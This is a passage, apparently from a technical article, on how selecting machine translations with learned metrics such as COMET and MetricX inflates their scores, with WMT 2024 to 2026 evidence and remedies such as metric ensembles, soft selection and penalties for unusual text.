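| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
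| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 |

In one translation direction, translations chosen with COMET looked better according to CometKiwi and MetricX, slightly worse according to BLEURT and clearly worse according to chrF. The usual advice to check with another metric doesn't help here, because it doesn't specify which one to trust. In the other three directions the learned metrics agreed with one another, but that is reassuring only if they don't share errors.

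The gain of 1.16 COMET points may overstate how much people prefer the output. According to Pombal and colleagues, people normally prefer the higher-scoring of two systems over 90% of the time when the difference exceeds one point. That calibration comes from systems compared without regard to interference, so they warn against applying it to a system that used COMET to choose its output.

They then looked at individual segments. As a control, they replaced the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one, using greedy decoding for both. COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of segments. When they instead kept the small model and chose its translations with COMET, agreement fell modestly, to about 63%. But in nearly all the remaining segments, about 33% of the total, COMET now rose while chrF fell. On average, a segment whose chrF score stayed the same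 gained almost two COMET points.

Choosing outputs with BLEURT produced a similar but weaker shift in COMET scores. The selection did not use COMET's scores, so the shift must come from something the two metrics have in common, which could be sensitivity to quality, shared errors or both.

### Does a lower chrF score mean worse translations?

A fall in chrF doesn't prove that the chosen translations are worse, because they may just use less predictable wording, as did the translations that professional translators preferred in Freitag and colleagues' 2021 study.

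Some of the fall may also come from the sampling. Greedy decoding picks the most probable words, which often match the reference, whereas MBR decoding chooses from 20 random samples. Even when Pombal and colleagues chose among those samples by chrF itself, the score was only 0.22 points higher than with greedy decoding.

COMET therefore probably overstates the benefit of selection and chrF probably understates it, so the two metrics together can't establish whether the translations improved at all. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that lexical metrics may be biased against translations selected with a learned metric, and leave measuring how much of the disagreement is real to future work.

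Human ratings indirectly support the suspicion that using COMET to choose translations inflates their COMET scores. One comparison used English–Chinese translations from WMT 2024. It measured Tower-v2-70B, which had used COMET for MBR decoding, and GPT-4, which people rated best in that language pair, against four weaker systems that hadn't used COMET. For a given advantage over the weaker systems in human ratings, Tower had a larger advantage in COMET than GPT-4 did. But GPT-4 and Tower differ in much more than the use of COMET. A cleaner test would have people rate Tower's translations with and without MBR decoding.

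### Estimating what the score would have been

Pombal and colleagues also propose a correction, MintAdjust, which needs no human ratings. It estimates what COMET would have scored a translation if nobody had optimised for COMET:

1. Take translations from a system that didn't use COMET to choose its output.
2. Score them with COMET and with four other metrics: chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
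3. Train a model to predict each COMET score from the other four. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.
4. Compute the other four scores for every translation by the systems under comparison, including the one that used COMET, and replace each COMET score with the prediction.
5. Average the predictions for each system and rank the systems.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that unaffected translations with a certain combination of xCOMET, MetricX, CometKiwi and chrF scores usually get 86 from COMET. If a translation chosen with COMET has the same four scores but gets 89 from COMET, MintAdjust lowers the 89 to 86. This removes an error that only COMET makes, but it would also remove a real improvement that only COMET can detect, and it keeps any inflation that the other metrics share.

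The test used WMT 2024 data from 11 language pairs and looked only at comparisons between Tower-v2-70B and its rivals. For each rival, let $p^h$ be the p-value for the hypothesis that Tower is better according to people, and $p^m$ the same for the metric. The metric's accuracy is the average of

$$1 - |p^h - p^m|$$

so it scores well by being confident when the human ratings are clear and uncertain when they aren't. The strong rivals were GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

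| Metric | All rivals | Strong rivals |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| CometKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| COMET | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

The correction produced a gain of 0.0001 over all rivals, which is negligible, and 0.0071 against strong rivals. More strikingly, COMET, the metric Tower had optimised, was at least as accurate as every other single metric, and switching to a different one would have made the evaluation slightly worse.

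xCOMET and CometKiwi may have the same figure, 0.6476, because both rank Tower above every rival with near certainty. $p^m$ is then the same in every comparison, and the result depends only on the human ratings. A rule that always put Tower first would probably get 0.6476 too, in which case neither metric did better than that rule.

Some variants of MintAdjust did better. The best variant learned from all the other systems and used only reference-based metrics, which raised its accuracy over all rivals to 0.8656. But Pombal and colleagues compared 18 combinations on the same test data, so selecting the best one probably inflated that figure somewhat too. All the tests also concern only one system, which had used one metric.

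### What happened in the public competitions?

The WMT 2024 competition was already a large-scale test of the usual advice to evaluate a system with metrics it wasn't optimised against. Tower-v2-70B, entered as Unbabel-Tower70B, had chosen its translations by MBR decoding with COMET, while the organisers' preliminary ranking combined two other metrics, MetricX and CometKiwi. Using different metrics did not remove Tower's advantage. Pombal and colleagues report that it ranked first in all 11 language pairs by automatic score, but not in all of them by human rating.

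For 2025 the organisers widened the mix. As Kocmi and colleagues explain, their ranking, called AutoRank, usually combined five metrics: MetricX-24, XCOMET-XL, CometKiwi-XL and two language-model judges. The judges were GPT-4.1 and Command A, both given a prompt called GEMBA-ESA and no reference. For each metric, let $x_s$ be the average score of system $s$. AutoRank first converts it to

$$z_s = \frac{x_s - \text{median}}{\text{maximum} - \text{25th percentile}}$$

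It then averages $z_s$ over the metrics and rescales the result so that the best system gets 1 and the worst of $N$ systems gets $N$. Using the 25th percentile instead of the minimum keeps one very bad system from squeezing the other systems' scores together. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, where nobody had shown that the learned metrics were reliable, the organisers used only chrF++.

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a translation model with 7 billion parameters, had the best AutoRank in every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. Professional annotators, native speakers and other bilingual raters then scored a selection of systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, reaching the top group of systems in 14 of the 16 language pairs, although the human translation ranked alone above it in four of those.

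The table shows five language pairs in which Shy-hunyuan-MT's AutoRank was 1.0. The human ranks include the human translation, and a range means the ratings didn't clearly separate a system from its neighbours. Scores are ESA out of 100, except for Korean, which uses MQM, where zero is the best score.

| English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human score | Human rank | Gemini 2.5 Pro, AutoRank | Human score | Human rank |
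|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | −2.5 | 1–3 | 2.5 | −2.7 | 1–3 |
| Chinese | 88.2 | 2–4 | 4.0 | 83.8 | 6–11 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 8–12 | 2.5 | 85.8 | 2–4 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 5 | 1.8 | 77.6 | 2 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 11–16 | 5.8 | 60.6 | 4 |

The automatic ranking exaggerated how good Shy-hunyuan-MT was, but the system was still good. Human evaluators put it in the top group for Korean and Italian and ranked it above Gemini for Chinese. Among systems that met the competition's limits on size and openness, it was in the top group for 10 language pairs.

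Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the system's training may explain the gap. Its developers had used reinforcement learning with two rewards, XCOMET-XXL and a GEMBA prompt given to the language model DeepSeek-V3. None of AutoRank's five metrics was identical to either reward, but three were closely related to one: the smaller XCOMET-XL and two other language models given a GEMBA prompt. The organisers had included GEMBA-ESA partly to reduce the bias towards systems that use reranking, but some participants had used it as a reward.

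This explanation also fits several other systems that had used metrics in training or reranking and dropped when people rated them. It remains tentative because nobody trained Shy-hunyuan-MT without those rewards for comparison. Pombal and colleagues had expected direct interference to distort evaluation more than indirect interference. Their filtering experiment fits that expectation, but if the organisers are right, indirect interference through reinforcement learning can also be severe.

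### Why did the Arabic ranking fail so badly?

The Egyptian Arabic result has a different cause, at least in part. People scored each of the four systems with the best AutoRank below 4 out of 100. They gave 77.0 to GPT-4.1 and 74.0 to Command A, which had worse AutoRanks of 6.7 and 8.6.

Kocmi and colleagues report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian variety that the task required. They point out that metrics without a reference usually receive no information about the target language. That can't be the whole explanation, because the GEMBA-ESA prompt named the target language, and MetricX and XCOMET had human references. But a text in Modern Standard Arabic can still convey the full meaning of the source, and learned metrics seem to reward that heavily. The 2022 version of COMET also penalised the wrong language only lightly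 when Zouhar and colleagues gave it Ukrainian in place of Russian.

A system can fail in this way without being optimised for a metric. ONLINE-B, a public translation service that the organisers added for comparison, scored only 1.7. The Arabic ranking is therefore better evidence of an error that the metrics don't penalise than of over-optimisation. However, an optimised system may be more likely to make the error, because its training does little to favour Egyptian Arabic if formal Arabic scores equally well.

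### Are the human rankings any better?

Human ratings also have serious faults. Kocmi and colleagues measured agreement by giving every annotator in a language pair the same control task. The average correlation between two annotators was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.28 for Japanese and 0.23 for Chinese. English–Czech and Czech–German each had only one annotator, so there was no agreement to measure.

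An expert who looked through the Serbian ratings found invented words that annotators hadn't marked and correct passages that they had marked as errors. Some systems had apparently lost points just for writing Serbian in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. The expert re-rated 40 documents for nine of the translations. Gemini, Shy-hunyuan-MT, GPT-4.1 and the human translation stayed near the top by almost every measure, while Claude 4 and ONLINE-B did notably worse than in the official ratings. The official ranking was unreliable in places, but the expert's ratings supported Shy-hunyuan-MT's high position.

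A system can exploit a metric's mistakes by searching for texts that the metric overrates, but it could not have done the same with these annotators, because they had never rated the candidates from which it chose its output. Their mistakes make a ranking noisier, and more ratings can reduce the noise. Annotators may also favour some styles over others, but an optimised system gains from this only if its metric favours the same styles.

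Language-model judges did better than learned metrics when Wu and colleagues tested them on the WMT 2025 translations, but the order of the two translations being compared often affected the verdict. For English–Chinese, swapping them changed GPT-5.4's verdict in about 17% of pairs and that of the older Gemini 2.5 Flash in about half.

Developers also start optimising for a good judge as soon as they find one. Wu and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to choose the translations they entered at WMT 2026, so evaluating their system with the same judge brings back direct interference. The judge would also be scoring text from its own model, because Gemini 3.5 Flash generated half of the candidates.

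### Letting people rate every system

Until 2025, automatic scores also influenced which systems people rated. Kocmi and colleagues took the eight systems with the best AutoRank among those that met the size and openness limits, then added the highest-ranked remaining systems until they had about 18 for each language pair. The others' official result was their AutoRank position. If the metrics underrated a good system badly enough, no annotator would see its translations, so the human ranking couldn't correct the mistake.

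The organisers dropped this filter for the next competition. WMT planned to have people evaluate every system, with dynamic sampling to keep this affordable, but reserved the right to leave out obviously bad ones. It also planned contrastive evaluation, in which annotators compare translations directly. The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the organisers' findings under the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

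Those human ratings included an entry from Kanojia and colleagues, who this time chose translations mainly by MetricX-24, with a penalty for the wrong language. The entry did as well as the best systems in the competition where the method had selected a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the strongest models in the pool, but fell as much as 17 ESA points behind those systems where it had selected another model's translation.

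They had chosen MetricX-24 after testing three metrics against the human ratings from 2025. Among the translations that people had rated best for each paragraph, its correlation with the human scores was 0.495, compared with 0.166 for xCOMET and 0.071 for CometKiwi. MetricX-24 also agreed best with people when the metrics ranked whole systems, but its average Kendall correlation was only 0.29. Ignoring ties, it put about 65% of pairs of systems in the right order. It was the best of the three metrics, but it still wasn't good enough to find the best translation reliably.

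### Correcting a metric with a small human sample

Having people rate every output is expensive, but a small sample of human ratings can remove a metric's bias. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) call their version of this idea prediction-powered evaluation in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*. It estimates how much better people would rate one system than another if they rated every output.

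Suppose both systems translate the same texts. People rate both translations of $L$ randomly chosen texts, and the metric scores those as well as the translations of $U$ more texts. For each text $j$, let $\Delta Y_j$ be the difference between the two systems in human ratings and $\Delta F_j$ the difference in metric scores. The estimate is

$$\hat{\delta} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{rated}} \Delta Y_j \;+\; \lambda\left[\frac{1}{U}\sum_{\text{unrated}} \Delta F_j - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{rated}} \Delta F_j\right]$$

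Without the part in brackets, this is the ordinary average of the human ratings. The bracketed part is the difference between the metric's average on the unrated texts and its average on the rated ones. Because the rated texts are a random sample, that difference is zero on average, however biased the metric is. If one system has inflated its metric score by 4 points on every text, the 4 points appear in both averages and cancel.

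For example, suppose people rate the optimised system 0.5 points higher than its rival. The metric gives it a lead of 4.2 points on the same texts and 4.0 on the unrated texts. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the estimate is

$$0.5 + 0.3 \times (4.0 - 4.2) = 0.44$$

The metric's 4-point lead has almost no influence on the estimate. The metric shows that the rated texts happened to suit the optimised system slightly better than the unrated texts did, and its only effect is to lower the estimate a little to correct for this.

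The weight $\lambda$ controls how much the metric counts. Gao and colleagues derive the value that gives the smallest variance and estimate it from the rated sample. With that value, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\Delta Y)}{L}\left(1 - r^2\,\frac{U}{L+U}\right)$$

where $r$ is the correlation between $\Delta Y$ and $\Delta F$. When there are many more unrated texts than rated ones, the metric therefore saves about $r^2$ of the ratings. A correlation of 0.6 would save 36%, so 128 rated texts would give the same precision as 200 without the metric. Even a metric with a negative correlation would help, since $\lambda$ would then be negative too.

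Gao and colleagues tested the method on six sets of translations from WMT 2022 to 2024 that people had rated in full. They repeatedly revealed 20 to 200 of the human ratings, hid 800 others and tried to recover the difference over the full set. When they used only scores from GEMBA, a language-model judge, the 95% confidence intervals were very narrow but contained the right answer only about 30% of the time. When they combined those scores with the revealed human ratings, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from the human ratings alone.

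The method is less dependable with very few ratings. In simulations with heavy-tailed scores, the standard significance test too often found differences that didn't exist when the rated sample was small. A permutation test, which repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random to see what chance alone would produce, was more reliable but less likely to detect real differences. Gao and colleagues also treat each human score as if annotators never disagreed, so any annotator bias carries over into the method's results.

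A metric that can barely tell good translations apart will save very little human rating. Suppose human score differences on single texts have a standard deviation of 20 points. A developer would need about 784 rated texts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points at the usual 5% level. A metric with a correlation of 0.5 with the human scores would reduce this to 588, but one with a correlation of 0.1 would reduce it only to 776. The near-zero correlations that Wu and colleagues found for learned metrics suggest that a value this low is realistic for today's best systems.

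Optimising for a metric probably reduces the savings further, because differences in its score then reflect quality less closely. A developer can limit this by basing the estimate on a metric that played no part in building either system. The correction applies only to the two systems that people rated. If the developer enlarges the candidate pool or trains the model further on the metric, the inflation may change, so people have to rate a new sample.

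## How can selection by metric be made safer?

A developer who chooses text with a learned metric can combine it with other metrics, search less, penalise unusual text or repair the metric. Each remedy addresses a different cause of over-optimisation. Human ratings of translations show a clear benefit only for combining metrics. The evidence for most of the other remedies comes from automatic scores or from questions with known answers.

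### Letting several metrics vote

Metrics make different mistakes, so a text that one metric overrates may get ordinary scores from the rest. Scores from different metrics are awkward to average, because MetricX counts error points while the 2022 COMET runs from 0 to 1. Kovacs and colleagues instead rank all the candidates by each metric, starting from 0 for the best, and output the candidate with the lowest average rank.

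Here are invented ranks for three translations of the hangover sentence:

| Candidate | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He isn't ill, he only has a hangover." | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "He's not sick, just badly hung over." | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| "He isn't ill, he only has a powerful cat." | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 |

Selecting by metric 1 alone would pick the cat, but the other two metrics outvote it. The vote would go wrong if the developer added three more metrics that ranked the candidates as metric 1 does. The cat's average would then fall to 0.67 and the first translation's would rise to 0.83, so the cat would win.

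Ranking also discards the size of each difference, so even the tiny gaps between XCOMET-XXL's scores for the online seller's reply would produce a full ranking from best to worst.

Kovacs and colleagues had people rate four ensembles of metrics in all six of their language pairs. The best one, labelled rankAvg:noNC, averaged the ranks from metrics whose licences allow commercial use, including MetricX, COMET22, BLEURT and several lexical metrics. Its translations had a significantly lower error penalty than greedy decoding (p < 0.001), and the difference remains significant after correcting for the four ensembles tested. It also had the best rating of any method in every language pair except English–Hindi. Selecting from the same 128 candidates with a single metric generally did no better than greedy decoding.

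The gain varied by domain. The table gives the average MQM penalty for each, where lower is better. The last column is for a two-step method that uses only MetricX and its reference-free version, MetricX-QE.

| Domain | Greedy decoding | MBR with MetricX | rankAvg:noNC | MetricX-QE filter, then MBR with MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German news | 1.95 | 3.47 | 2.16 | 2.05 |
| English–German user reviews | 3.66 | 3.30 | 2.81 | 3.09 |
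| English–German social media | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1.04 | 1.65 |
| English–German speech | 3.59 | 3.37 | 2.88 | 2.61 |
| Chinese–English news | 3.56 | 3.90 | 3.90 | 3.83 |
| Chinese–English user reviews | 2.28 | 2.93 | 2.06 | 2.39 |
| Chinese–English manuals | 1.70 | 2.60 | 1.58 | 2.76 |

Rank averaging beat greedy decoding in five of the seven domains and lost in both news domains. The samples are small, and none of the seven differences is significant on its own.

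Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the ensemble works because its members have different biases. It may also help that the ensemble optimises each member less. Over 14 language pairs, MBR decoding with MetricX cut the average MetricX score from 1.58 to 0.66 error points, while the ensemble rankAvg:noNC cut it only to 1.09. The ensemble's chrF was 57.4, close to the 57.2 of greedy decoding, whereas MetricX alone lowered chrF to 50.3. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. That would require comparing the ensemble with MBR decoding that uses a single metric and a smaller pool of candidates, so that the metric's score improves by about as much as it does with the ensemble.

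Running an ensemble of many metrics takes computing time, and the largest metrics, such as XCOMET-XXL, needed a graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory. An ensemble also makes evaluation harder, because a developer who has used every good metric to choose the text has none left to check the result. MintAdjust also combines several metrics, but it doesn't help choose the text because it only corrects the score that a developer reports afterwards.

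### When the metrics share a mistake

Averaging can't remove an error that all the metrics make. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, work out what shared errors cost when $m$ equally good scorers together choose between a right and a wrong answer. Suppose that each scorer's lead for the right answer averages 1 and varies between questions with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the leads of any two scorers have a correlation of $\eta$, the ensemble chooses correctly with probability

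$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{\sigma^2\,(1+\eta\,(m-1))}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 2$, a single scorer is right 69% of the time. Ten independent scorers would be right 94% of the time, but ten with a correlation of 0.5 would be right only 75% of the time. Adding any number of similar scorers after that could raise the figure only to 76%.

Translation metrics seem closer to the correlated case. Kovacs and colleagues averaged the scores of XCOMET-XXL, XCOMET-XL and COMET22, three metrics from one family, and compared the average with the human penalties. For Chinese–English, the Kendall correlation was 0.348, barely above the 0.336 for XCOMET-XL alone. For English–German, it was 0.140, compared with 0.134.

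A developer could also train several copies of one metric from different random starting weights and average their scores. This reduces errors that depend on the starting weights, but copies trained on the same ratings will probably share other errors. For example, if too few of the rated texts contain wrong numbers, every copy is likely to penalise wrong numbers too lightly.

Rank averaging gives every metric equal weight, so a group of similar metrics can dominate. Wang and colleagues show that the best weights in their model depend on how the metrics' errors overlap. Two nearly identical metrics should each get about half the usual weight. They learn the weights by sampling answers to a small set of questions and adjusting the weights to favour the correct answers. They report that this makes selection more robust on science questions with pictures and on maths problems. Software can mark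 those answers, but a translation developer would need people to rate the sample.

### Filtering before MBR decoding

Two-step selection uses a reference-free metric to shorten the list of candidates before MBR decoding, which reduces the number of metric calls. Filtering 128 candidates down to 32 cuts the total from 16,384 to 1,152.

The second step might also correct mistakes from the first. The filter compares each candidate with the source, which MetricX doesn't do during MBR decoding. MBR decoding then rejects a candidate that the filter overrated if it is unlike the others. The human ratings give this idea only limited support. In the table above, filtering with MetricX-QE and then choosing with MetricX had a higher penalty than greedy decoding in five of seven domains. The two metrics are closely related, so the second step may repeat many of the first step's mistakes.

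Using a wider mix of learned metrics in the second step lowered the penalty from 3.59 to 2.48 for English–German speech and from 3.66 to 2.68 for English–German reviews, but raised it from 3.56 to 4.11 for Chinese–English news. The variety of the metrics seems to matter more than the number of steps.

Filtering may also save little time. Chen and colleagues measured an average of 53.52 seconds to generate 512 candidates for one segment and 1.40 seconds to score them by MBR decoding with COMET-22. Filtering is more useful with a very large metric or an ensemble, because scoring takes longer.

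### Searching less

A smaller pool of candidates is less likely to contain a badly overrated text, but also less likely to contain an excellent one. In *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024) found that quality declined beyond 32 candidates when their reward model was trained on little data. A better reward model would justify a larger pool, so 32 isn't a general limit.

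The effect of Chen and colleagues' early stopping method varies between translation models. In one of its faster settings, the method can stop after 32 candidates. When they used this setting to rerank translations of WMT 2025 texts with CometKiwi-22, Hy-MT2's GEMBA-MQM score improved from −4.88 to −4.65, but TranslateGemma's worsened from −6.80 to −7.03 and Qwen3-8B's from −18.24 to −18.60. No human raters assessed these translations. Early stopping saves time, but its stopping rule uses only the metric score, so it can't detect the point where quality starts to fall.

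Soft selection keeps the whole pool but doesn't always take the top score. It draws a candidate at random, with probabilities that rise with the scores $S_i$:

$$\Pr(\text{choose } y_i) = \frac{e^{\gamma S_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma S_j}}$$

At $\gamma = 0$ every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, and as $\gamma$ grows the method approaches ordinary reranking. Suppose a flawed text scores 8 and two good ones score 2.5 and 2. At $\gamma = 1$, the system chooses the flawed text more than 99% of the time. At $\gamma = 0.1$ this falls to 47%, but the scores then barely affect the choice between the two good texts.

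Khalaf and colleagues reduce the influence of extreme scores by converting scores to ranks before tuning $\gamma$. They look for the value of $\gamma$ at which a higher rank no longer goes with higher quality among the texts the system would select. A stronger reward model or a language-model judge measures quality in a one-time calibration. In a simulation where the scorer was wrong only about the top 5% of responses, tuned soft selection gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary selection once the pool reached roughly 50 candidates.

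In that simulation, the researchers built the error and knew the true quality of every response. The calibration method also assumes quality has at most one peak, which isn't always true, so a cautious developer would test several settings across the whole range. If the metric is accurate, soft selection loses some quality whenever it doesn't pick the best text.

### Penalising unusual text

Another approach is to lower a candidate's score if it is unlike what the model usually writes. Jinnai and colleagues call theirs a regularised form of best-of-$N$. It combines reranking with MBR decoding:

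$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \text{pool}} \left[R(x,y) + \beta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{y' \in \text{pool}} U(y,y')\right]$$

$R$ is the reward model's score and $U$ is the similarity between two responses, calculated from their sentence vectors. At $\beta = 0$ the method is ordinary best-of-$N$, and with a very large $\beta$ it becomes MBR decoding. A response unlike the rest of the pool can be selected only if its reward is high enough to make up for its low similarity.

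Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, tested the method by using each of five reward models to choose from 128 responses. They used a sixth, Eurus-RM-7B, as the judge. The table shows how often Eurus-RM-7B scored the regularised choice above the ordinary best-of-$N$ choice on prompts that test harmlessness, with ties counting as half a win. The third column gives the same figure for a random response.

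| Reward model | Rank correlation with the judge | Random response wins | Regularised choice wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP-Large | 0.09 | 52.7% | 62.2% |
| SHP-XL | 0.14 | 46.3% | 57.1% |
| PairRM | 0.36 | 28.0% | 50.0% |
| OASST | 0.37 | 26.7% | 52.1% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.60 | 7.1% | 49.9% |

The penalty helped most where the reward model was nearly useless. With SHP-Large as the reward model, ordinary selection did worse than picking a response at random. The penalty made no difference with the most accurate reward model. On two other sets of prompts, responses chosen with the penalty won between 49.0% and 52.5% of comparisons. If a better reward model is available, a developer will probably gain more from using it than from adding the penalty to a poor one.

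The choice of penalty also matters. Ichihara and colleagues tried penalising responses to which the language model gave a low probability as well. This never beat ordinary best-of-$N$, and with one reward model it won only 13.9% of comparisons. They found that the language model tends to give shorter responses a higher probability, so this penalty can favour short answers. Jinnai and colleagues add that "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" count as entirely different texts when compared by probability, but are close together when compared as sentence vectors.

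A simpler rule that subtracts $\beta/|y|$, where $|y|$ is the length of the response in tokens, won between 49.9% and 54.8% of comparisons. This rule favours longer responses. Since another reward model judged the comparisons, part of that gain might only reflect a bias towards length that the two models share.

To set $\beta$ without human labels, both studies use a development set of 1,000 prompts. They try a range of values, use Eurus to score the responses selected with each one, and keep the value with the highest average score. Jinnai and colleagues found that about ten prompts were enough to get close to the best value. Tuning $\beta$ this way takes much less compute than scoring every candidate with Eurus in daily use, but Eurus's errors still affect which value is chosen. Both studies also used Eurus to evaluate the final results, without any human ratings.

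Yu and colleagues use a small neural network to measure how unusual a response is. They train it on the language model's ordinary responses to predict the reward model's internal representation of each one. The network predicts poorly for responses unlike those it was trained on, so they subtract its squared error, times a weight, from the reward. Training requires prompts but no labels. The table gives the accuracy of the responses chosen from 512 candidates.

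| Task | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

These improvements are real, because software checked the answers. But on two of the three tasks, choosing the most typical response and ignoring the reward model worked even better, so with a pool this large, using the reward model made the results worse. The weight of the penalty also matters. In a separate test on GSM8K, a light penalty raised accuracy only from 71.2% to 72.5%, while a heavy one raised it to 81.0%.

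A typical translation can be wrong, even though typical maths answers are often right. If a model regularly translates *Kater* as "cat", a penalty for unusual text favours that mistake. The penalty also lowers the scores of good translations that the model rarely writes, such as the human translator's "The outbreak occurred 'predictably'".

### Training the metric on what it selects

Kovacs and colleagues propose training a metric on the kind of text that a search picks for its high scores. A developer would select translations with the metric, pay people to mark the errors in them, and train the metric on those annotations. The training data would then include the translations that the metric misjudges most, with correct ratings.

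Kovacs and colleagues haven't tested this retraining, and they expect it to be slow and expensive. At the 38 seconds per paragraph that annotators took in an earlier ESA study, 10,000 ratings would take more than 100 hours. They also warn that the new metric might work only for the translation model and utility metric that produced the examples. Selection with the retrained metric will also expose whatever mistakes it still makes, so the developer may have to repeat the process. As a possible alternative, they suggest adversarial training, in which a generator and a metric are trained against each other.

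Synthetic errors cost much less. To train MetricX-25, Juraska and colleagues used synthetic examples that include unrelated sentences, translations that add or omit content, and translations without punctuation. They also label the source and target languages in the input, including the national variety where it matters. MetricX-24, which helped to rank the Egyptian Arabic translations at WMT 2025, had no such labels. MetricX-25 agreed better with human ratings of individual translations, but Juraska and colleagues didn't test it for selecting outputs.

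Training a metric on synthetic errors may only partly fix the problems it targets. MetricX-25 still gave middling scores to empty translations. Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET on synthetic examples with wrong numbers and names, but selecting with lexical metrics gave more accurate translations than selecting with the retrained model.

### Checking for known errors directly

A developer can leave the metric alone and reject certain errors before it scores anything. For translation, the steps might be:

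1. Remove empty candidates and those that a language identifier places in the wrong language.
2. Compare the numbers in each remaining candidate with those in the source, and remove any candidate with a mismatch.
3. Check names in the same way, using a list of accepted translations where one exists.
4. Choose among the remaining candidates with the metric or an ensemble. If none remain, use the greedy translation and flag it for a person to read.

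These checks take little computing time, and a high metric score can't override them. The evidence is strongest for the language check. When Kanojia and colleagues applied one to their pseudo-references, few of its alarms were false. Reinforcement learning with a language check and a reward for matching words produced translations that native speakers preferred to the starting model's.

Checks on numbers and names need more care, because a translator may correctly turn "12" into "a dozen" or convert miles to kilometres, and a name may have several accepted spellings in another alphabet. A strict rule would reject some of the best translations, so it may be safer to deduct points for a mismatch than to remove the candidate. The size of the deduction needs tuning, ideally against human ratings.

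These checks catch only errors that someone has anticipated and can describe in a rule. "Don't have it in stock yet" is in the right language and contains no wrong number or name, so it would pass every step that comes before metric scoring.
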